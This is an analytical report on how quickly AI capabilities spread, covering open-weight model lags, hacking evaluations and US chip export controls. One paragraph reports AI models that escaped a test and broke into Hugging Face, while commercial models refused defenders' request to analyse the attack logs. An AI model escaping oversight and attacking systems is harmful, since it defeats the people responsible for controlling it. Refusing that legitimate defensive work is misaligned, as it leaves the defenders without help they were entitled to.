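| Average time to deploy protection | 6-month window | 12-month window | No publication at all |
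|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 months | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Starting from the middle row, doubling the window adds 12 percentage points, while doubling the speed of deployment adds 22. A long window helps little against very fast adversaries. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending it forever adds almost nothing.

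The constant rate probably makes windows look worse than they are. It gives adversaries a 7 or 8 percent chance of finding a substitute in the first month, when rivals are still training their own models and the cost of catching up has hardly begun to fall. If adversaries instead took exactly 12.6 months, the same average, the six-month window in the worked case would succeed 63 percent of the time. The constant rate is more realistic for theft, which can happen on any day.

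*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of such windows, based on modelling a week-by-week race over individual software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The paper estimates each side's weekly chance of completing a step with a given AI model. From those estimates, it calculates that an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks to be ready, while a defender using the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the earlier Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the defender ships first.

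Giving both sides a better model therefore helps defenders little. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' welfare barely changes. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, when there are two flaws, the best window lasts 24 weeks and brings the frequency of attacks back to 0.27. Having some window was better than having none in 80 to 95 percent of the trials in which Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates. The estimates are uncertain because they came from five simulated experts, all of them GPT-5.1 in different roles.

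The result also depends on Landolt and colleagues' assumption that attackers stay on the older model until the window closes. Commey drops this assumption, and at Commey's baseline rate, the chance that sophisticated adversaries would still have no substitute after 24 weeks is only about 65 percent. Landolt and colleagues are also generous about patching. They treat an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw as the time by which every user has installed the patch, although an average implies that many take longer.

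*The Oracle's Gambit* is harsher than Commey on another point. An attacker can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw the patch closes, so releasing a fix speeds up attacks on everyone who has yet to install it. Commey's formula instead treats the defenders' progress and the adversaries' as independent.

### Release dates and working substitutes

Published lags, such as AISI's for open-weight models, measure the time between two developers' releases of models with similar scores. Commey's λ sets the average diffusion lag for a particular actor and job. That lag can be shorter or longer than the time between releases.

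The delay is shorter for an actor that steals the weights, distils a hosted model or rents access under a false name, since none of these requires waiting for a rival's release. An actor with several independent routes waits only until the first one opens. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restriction alone may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk. This would happen if users turned away by one provider switched to models that nobody monitors.

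The wait is longer when using a model requires several things, because use can begin only once the last of them is in place. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. A national laboratory with such a cluster could start using the model the day Moonshot published the weights, while a small hospital had gained very little. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use, and found that open release looks worse whenever defenders take longer than adversaries to start using the same downloaded model.

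Defenders can also have access to a hosted model and still be unable to use it for their work. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Commey, its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran themselves. The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse. Safeguards therefore slowed the defenders while the attacker worked without them, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

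Commey's actors either have an adequate substitute or don't, but whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. R Street's *Model Panic*, a commentary from an American think tank that favours open models, puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack and then stalled. On the day it came out, GLM-5.2 may have been an adequate substitute for someone searching code for flaws, but it was not adequate for someone who wanted to take over a whole network unaided. A single λ for "hacking" averages over such cases, and an analyst can make withholding look pointless by choosing the easier task or effective by choosing the harder one.

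Finally, Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently, but a foreign open-weight release reaches both on the same day. Such releases don't affect the first two propositions, each of which uses only one population's rate, but they shorten the dangerous period in which adversaries have the capability and defenders don't. If they account for 0.5 per year of both baseline rates, the expected length of that period falls from 0.45 to 0.29 discounted years, and control's score improves by about 0.07. This doesn't change the baseline ranking, so the independence assumption matters much less here than the benefits and tail costs do.

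### Whether to count other people's releases

Much of this reasoning goes back to an argument over GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI withheld for most of 2019. Critics of the delay drew a comparison with computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison holds.

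Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure works for software because a patch is often easy to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads automatically. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help it build better bomb shelters. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, relied on people's trust in a voice they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do net harm more often in AI research than in computer security.

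Their framework describes most of Commey's quantities in words. The chance that an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, which they call *counterfactual possession*, corresponds to 1 − e^(−λh). They add that an attacker must be able to apply the knowledge. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Commey's result that opportunists gain nearly the full value of a release thus holds only for those who can use it. Most opportunists cannot use a research paper, but a model that carries out the attack itself requires much less skill, so far more people fall into the zone.

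The two analyses disagree about how to treat releases by other developers. Commey counts an expected release by a rival or a foreign laboratory as another route to a substitute, so it raises λ and weakens the case for withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument that somebody else will publish soon, and want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make.

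Which approach is right depends on who is deciding. A single laboratory that can't influence its rivals would misjudge the effect of withholding if it ignored what they are about to publish. A government or an industry body that sets rules for many laboratories at once can change how often such releases happen, so a high λ is partly a result of its own policy. If every laboratory follows Commey's reasoning separately, each release shortens the wait for a substitute and strengthens the next laboratory's case for releasing. The laboratories could end up publishing models that they all would have preferred to see withheld. A rule that binds only American laboratories would remove part of that pressure, and how much would depend on how closely Chinese open-weight models follow.

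## Measured gaps between leading and following models

In 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the American frontier on most measures of general ability. Estimates for a single model can range from two months to more than eight, because researchers use different tests and rules for deciding when a following model has caught up.

### How researchers measure a lag

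To measure a follower's lag, a researcher finds when a leading model first reached the score of the follower's new model. The lag is the time from that date to the new model's release. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

A lag measured this way shows how long ago the leading models reached the followers' current level of ability. But when a new danger appears, defenders need to know how long followers will take to match today's best model, and researchers can only forecast that.

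Single tests are a poor basis for either figure, since models soon approach full marks and each test suits some models better than others. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index assumes one underlying ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test:

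*expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150.

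### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in ability was 7 points. The gap had sometimes closed completely. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

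Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. This rule favors followers, because an open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the simulated samples that Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag becomes six months.

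The 8-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This lag is longer than the one for open-weight models, probably in part because Meta, an American company, published many of the leading open-weight models early in that period.

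Another method is to fix a series of scores and time how long open-weight models take to reach each one. Applied to the scores that Epoch AI had published by August 2026, it gives these lags:

| Index score | First model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 5.4 months |
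| 145 | o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.2 months |

The lag seems to grow, but raising the thresholds in the last two rows by one point, to 151 and 156, shortens the lags to 5.1 and 5.3 months. Releases are so few that a near miss can change a result by weeks or months. For example, a DeepSeek model from September 2025 scored 0.01 points below the 145 threshold.

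### One model, several lags

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine sets of tests and found it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked as good as American models that were only two months old. In its own technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

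The most popular index, from the company Artificial Analysis, gives one of the shortest lags. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used it to match every record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model that scored as well, and found that V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. scaling01 objects that Artificial Analysis decides by hand how much each test counts, gives 58 percent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, and ignores how difficult each test is. On this view, the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

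| Basis of comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's long simulated attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI's nine sets of tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
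| First closed model with at least its score on Epoch AI's index | GPT-5 | 8.6 months |

CAISI's results suggest why the answers differ. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, close to the 96 to 100 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. On CAISI's own private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, they scored 46 and 79 percent. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so V4 Pro's low scores did not influence the choice. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

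The same argument broke out over Kimi K3 in July. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the new model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Of the 35 tests in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But scaling01 pointed out that the tests didn't cover hacking, biology, chemistry or work with very long documents.

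scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 157.3 points, which still puts it between the same two OpenAI models, from February and March. On Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old model. For a general comparison, about five months is better supported than the claim that the lead had disappeared.

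### Hacking and other particular abilities

Policies against misuse need a measure of the lag in the specific dangerous ability, because a general index can hide large differences between abilities. For hacking, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months in 2025. The newer range is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and on two kinds of test.

The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill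 or because it could not keep a long plan going.

Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

The autumn estimates are near the middle of AISI's range or at its upper end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. This implies a lag of about five months, from Mythos 5's release in June to the date by which Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights.

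The lag in visual reasoning is similar. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Which way the errors run

Most of the known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. Developers can train a model on material that resembles public tests, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly for this reason. For example, GLM-5.2's developer placed it between two Anthropic models from April and May 2026, but it scored 42 percent on CAISI's private programming test, against 61 percent for the May model and 80 percent for Mythos Preview.

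Averages can hide such weaknesses, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and argues for them, warns in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). He suspects that the Artificial Analysis index represents the true frontier poorly, and expects open models to stay closest to it in coding, where public data is plentiful and computers can check the answers.

Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter, because outsiders date a capability from when the leader releases it, not from when the leader first has it. GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026). Followers hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month to the real gap.

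A follower that learns a skill through distillation, by copying a leader's outputs, really has the skill, so the short lag is genuine. But distillation may work better for some skills than for others, so a good average can hide poor results elsewhere. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. A lag that depends on distillation could also lengthen if leaders restricted access to their models, though it is unclear how much of the lag does depend on it. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had been rising faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and lists distillation as one of several possible explanations, including that following is easier than leading. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of the catching up so far but matters less as models learn more from trial and error.

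A few other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. AISI and CAISI also usually test leading models with some safeguards switched off. An attacker whom those safeguards would stop cannot use the full capabilities that the testers measured, so an open-weight model may already be the best one available to that attacker.

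### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues think followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose tests typical of each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the reasoning era, which began in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

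Three eras are too few to establish such a rule, and the result depends on which model one takes as the start. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. By the time a follower matches the model that opened an era, the leaders have released better ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb calculates that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 in June 2026. But Lambert, writing in February 2026, saw a steady gap of about six months and expected six to nine. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, although its two studies covered different periods and calculated the lag differently. Followers did get closer in hacking up to mid-2026, but for general ability the evidence fits a lag of about six months with no clear trend.

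### Why a steady lag can mean a growing gap

Even if the lag stays the same, followers can fall further behind in ability:

*gap in ability ≈ speed of the leader's progress × lag*

Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. A six-month lag would therefore equal 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. CFR suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster.

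The effect is clearer in time horizons, which scaling01 estimates are doubling about every four months for software work. Suppose a leader can handle eight-hour tasks and a follower, eight months or two doublings behind, can handle two-hour tasks. A year later, the leader can handle 64-hour tasks and the follower 16-hour tasks. The lag is still eight months and the ratio is still four to one, but the difference has grown from 6 hours to 48. If horizons instead doubled every two months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 16 to one.

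Sudden jumps make the lag hard to predict. On an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. A follower that stayed six months behind the old trend would have needed about 13 months to match it. In July, scaling01 extended the trends of the two leading Chinese developers on Epoch AI's general index and forecast that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, almost nine months after its announcement. Moonshot seems to have been quicker, at least on simulated networks. It promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a later Anthropic model on those networks, within seven months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

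### The wait for a model that runs on a gaming card

The largest open-weight models need many specialised chips, so people who own only a gaming computer have to wait longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated this wait at a year or less.

Epoch AI's later scores suggest that the lag was still about a year in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released that April, has 35 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI gives the model 145 points, a level OpenAI's o3 had reached 12 months earlier. The uncertainty is large, since the 90 percent interval for the score corresponds to lags of 8 to 16 months, and compression can make the model somewhat less capable. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a similar-sized model released the same month, was more than 15 months behind.

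Earlier models that run on gaming cards were closer to the frontier. The same calculation gives a lag of six months for Google's Gemma 3 27B in March 2025. This is thin evidence of a trend, but it doesn't suggest that such models are catching up with the leaders.

In the same month as the small Qwen model, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which was about five months behind by this measure. An actor with enough chips to run the largest open-weight models therefore had access to a given level of general ability about seven months before an actor with a single gaming card. If hacking followed the same pattern, the ability that Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 would reach gaming cards in the spring of 2027. The ability to attack whole networks could take longer to arrive, because open-weight models are further behind on long tasks.

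## Chip export controls: effects on model quality and on computing capacity

In 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the American frontier by months, while China had only a fraction of America's computing capacity. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and to the machines that make them. Officials have given several reasons for these controls, and each implies a different test of success.

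### What officials wanted from the controls

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, given three weeks before the first chip export rule, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, justified the rule more narrowly in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. The rule required licences for the most powerful chips, for goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to advanced Chinese chip factories. Americans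 also needed a licence to support those factories.

BIS's 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, cites China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which draws civilian companies and universities into defence work. If civilian buyers share their chips with the army, a ban on military buyers alone will fail. This helps explain why the controls cover the whole country.

Toner told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the military justification fits the rule badly, because a drone carries a small chip and surveillance tools such as face recognition don't need a giant data centre. She thinks the controls make more sense as a way to stop China from building very advanced AI, which is the aim officials emphasised later. The aim then changed again when, according to Toner, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market,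 so that every sale to China counts as a success.

Toner sees "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is", which she blames partly on the technology's complexity and partly on politics. Hurting China was one of the few aims that people in Washington shared, so they could support a control without agreeing on how to tell whether it was working.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious version came in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions that depended on the buyer's country. It applied even to chips made abroad if the factory relied on certain American technology. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the main limits:

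- **Close allies.** Eighteen countries and territories could buy without restriction.
- **Most other countries.** Each could import about 50,000 advanced chips for ordinary buyers, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 more over two years.
- **China and other countries under an American arms embargo.** The existing near-total ban stayed in place.
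- **Small orders.** Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap.

*Silent Saboteurs*, an early-2025 analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, infers three aims from the rule's design: keeping frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, tying other countries to American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative, and denying China both chips and unpublished models. To serve the first aim, the rule required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

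The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Companies would need a licence to send certain countries the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes this threshold as adjustable. The control extended to models trained abroad on controlled chips and to modified versions of them.

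A rough calculation shows what the caps allowed. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a large training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, a country with 50,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about two months, while a buyer with 1,700 would need more than four and a half years. But 1,700 chips would be enough for 26 installations of Kimi K3, at the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for each.

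The small-order exemption was therefore compatible with a frontier target but useless for a fixed-capability one, because a small group could have bought all the chips it needed to misuse an open-weight model. Better algorithms would also have weakened the threshold of 10^26 operations. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, a developer could match a model at the threshold a year later with only 10^25 operations and need no licence to export the weights.

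Almost none of this took effect. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. The law firm Gibson Dunn had expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating the Trump administration, according to its client alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, in a new rule that also restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting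 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Licences for the H20 and H200

The first rule on sales to China banned the H100. Nvidia then sold China a modified version, the H800, until the government banned that too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was even slower and complied with the new limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to license them that July.

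In January 2026 the administration went further and opened the way for sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a seller must show that exports to China will not delay orders from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers have received.

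BIS says these conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. But the 50 percent limit applies to each product separately, so it does not set the ratio between the two countries' total capacity. American buyers also get newer chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

| Date | Stated aim | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sullivan: the largest possible lead in advanced chips | Frontier target, measured against a rival state |
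| October 2022 | BIS: fewer chips for weapons, military planning and repression | Denial of particular uses, mainly through lower capacity |
| January 2025 | White House: keep frontier training in America and allied countries, and unpublished weights away from adversaries | Frontier target, with a longer diffusion lag for unpublished models |
| January 2026 | BIS: keep American technology superior and Chinese computing below the American level | Relative capacity |

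None of these aims is to keep a fixed level of dangerous capability away from small groups. The October 2022 aims come closest, but they concern what one government does with its chips.

### Behind by months and by multiples

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

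Cottier and Bye started from satellite photographs. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building show how much heat it can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can use. Moving fans and a plume of water vapour suggested which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

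Analysts compare chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Each 910C counts as 0.76, which gives Horinger 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, or between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

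Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a strong model. If Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, the site could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or about ten weeks at half that efficiency.

Comparing only the largest sites could overstate the gap if China spread its chips over more data centres, but production figures also show a large gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's full report estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million more powerful chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The measure ignores memory, networking and software, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's poorer software makes the real gap wider.

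Electricity is a much smaller constraint. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. These figures include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI.

Chinese developers also use smuggled chips, licensed imports and computers rented abroad, so Huawei's output understates their computing capacity. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the total AI computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In its strict scenario, the American government stops smuggling, enforces limits on remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, and the ratio rises from 6 to 12 in 2027. In its transactional scenario, Chinese firms may rent American chips through large American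 cloud companies, and the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio also depends on how many chips China can make.

| Chinese chip production by 2030 | Gap under strict enforcement | Gap under the transactional approach |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
| Grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times |

Assuming American capacity is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves China with 40 percent less computing power in 2030 if Chinese production grows quickly, and about 70 percent less if it grows slowly. Chinese capacity can still grow while the ratio of American to Chinese capacity rises. If American capacity quadrupled and the ratio doubled, for example, Chinese capacity would double.

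Falling training costs help explain why a large gap in computing capacity can coexist with a small lag in model quality. Suppose strict enforcement halves a Chinese developer's computing power, and that this affects training as much as doubling the cost would. By the earlier formula for waiting times, the developer's models would arrive about three months later, or two to eight months later across the range of estimates. Estimates of a single model's lag already differ by that much, so observers might not notice the delay. But the developer would have half the computing power it otherwise would for as long as the control lasted.

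### What capacity buys when models are equal

Two hypothetical developers have equally good models, but one has 600 units of computing capacity and the other has 100. The figures in this example are invented, but the sixfold gap matches the starting point of Rhodium's strict scenario. Each developer spends 30 units on training its next model and 40 on serving ten million customers. The last column shows the smaller developer after a control has halved its capacity.

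| Use of capacity | Leader | Follower | Follower after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Serving customers | 40 (10 million) | 40 (10 million) | 20 (5 million) |
| Everything else | 530 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 100 | 50 |

A sixfold gap in total capacity becomes an almost eighteenfold gap in the capacity left after training and serving customers. The control then leaves the follower with half its customers and no spare capacity, but the follower can still train the same model. Benchmark scores alone would therefore show no effect from the control.

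Spare capacity can run more copies of a model. Suppose each unit runs a thousand copies, each copy makes one attempt to break into a well-defended network, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The leader's 530,000 copies have a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success, and the follower's 30,000 have a 26 percent chance. Against a weaker network, where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, both are almost certain to get in. Extra capacity is therefore most useful against hard targets, or when an attacker or defender has many systems to cover.

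A developer can also get better results from the same model by letting one copy reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Or it can run more experiments, which affect the quality of its future models. A follower that gives up experiments to protect its training run may keep pace for a while but fall behind later, especially if AI systems start to run much of the research. It can avoid some of this loss by copying methods the leader has already tested.

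Computing capacity matters most in a contest between states, because a government with more chips can run more cyber operations, analysis and weapons research with the same model. Limiting China's capacity does little to stop a terrorist group that needs only one copy of a model, or to prevent an American company from losing control of its own system.

### How much of the gap the controls caused

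The evidence that export controls limit China's computing capacity is fairly strong because Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. According to Rhodium's 2025 analysis, DeepSeek has acknowledged that American controls limit its access to chips and slow its progress.

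The controls also limit Huawei's ability to make substitutes. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects this to leave SMIC with about half the transistor density of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, until at least 2030. The most immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy.

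Huawei partly avoided that shortage by stockpiling. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but Rhodium Group notes that the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to buy. Epoch AI attributes 430,000 of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 to memory stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025 and another 80,000 to newly smuggled memory, together about a third of the year's production. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

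Finished chips and rented computing capacity also leaked through the controls. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, came under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation and delayed sanctions for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist in November 2026. The record since 2022 therefore shows the effect of controls with gaps, and tighter controls might have had a larger effect.

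The effect on quality is much harder to establish. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, approached the performance of OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after that model appeared, and DeepSeek charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price. Supporters of the controls could say that DeepSeek used chips bought before the rules tightened, while critics could say that scarcity pushed it to find more efficient methods, and both may be right. Rhodium points out that developers outside China could adopt the same published methods and use the savings to build larger models, so efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more chips.

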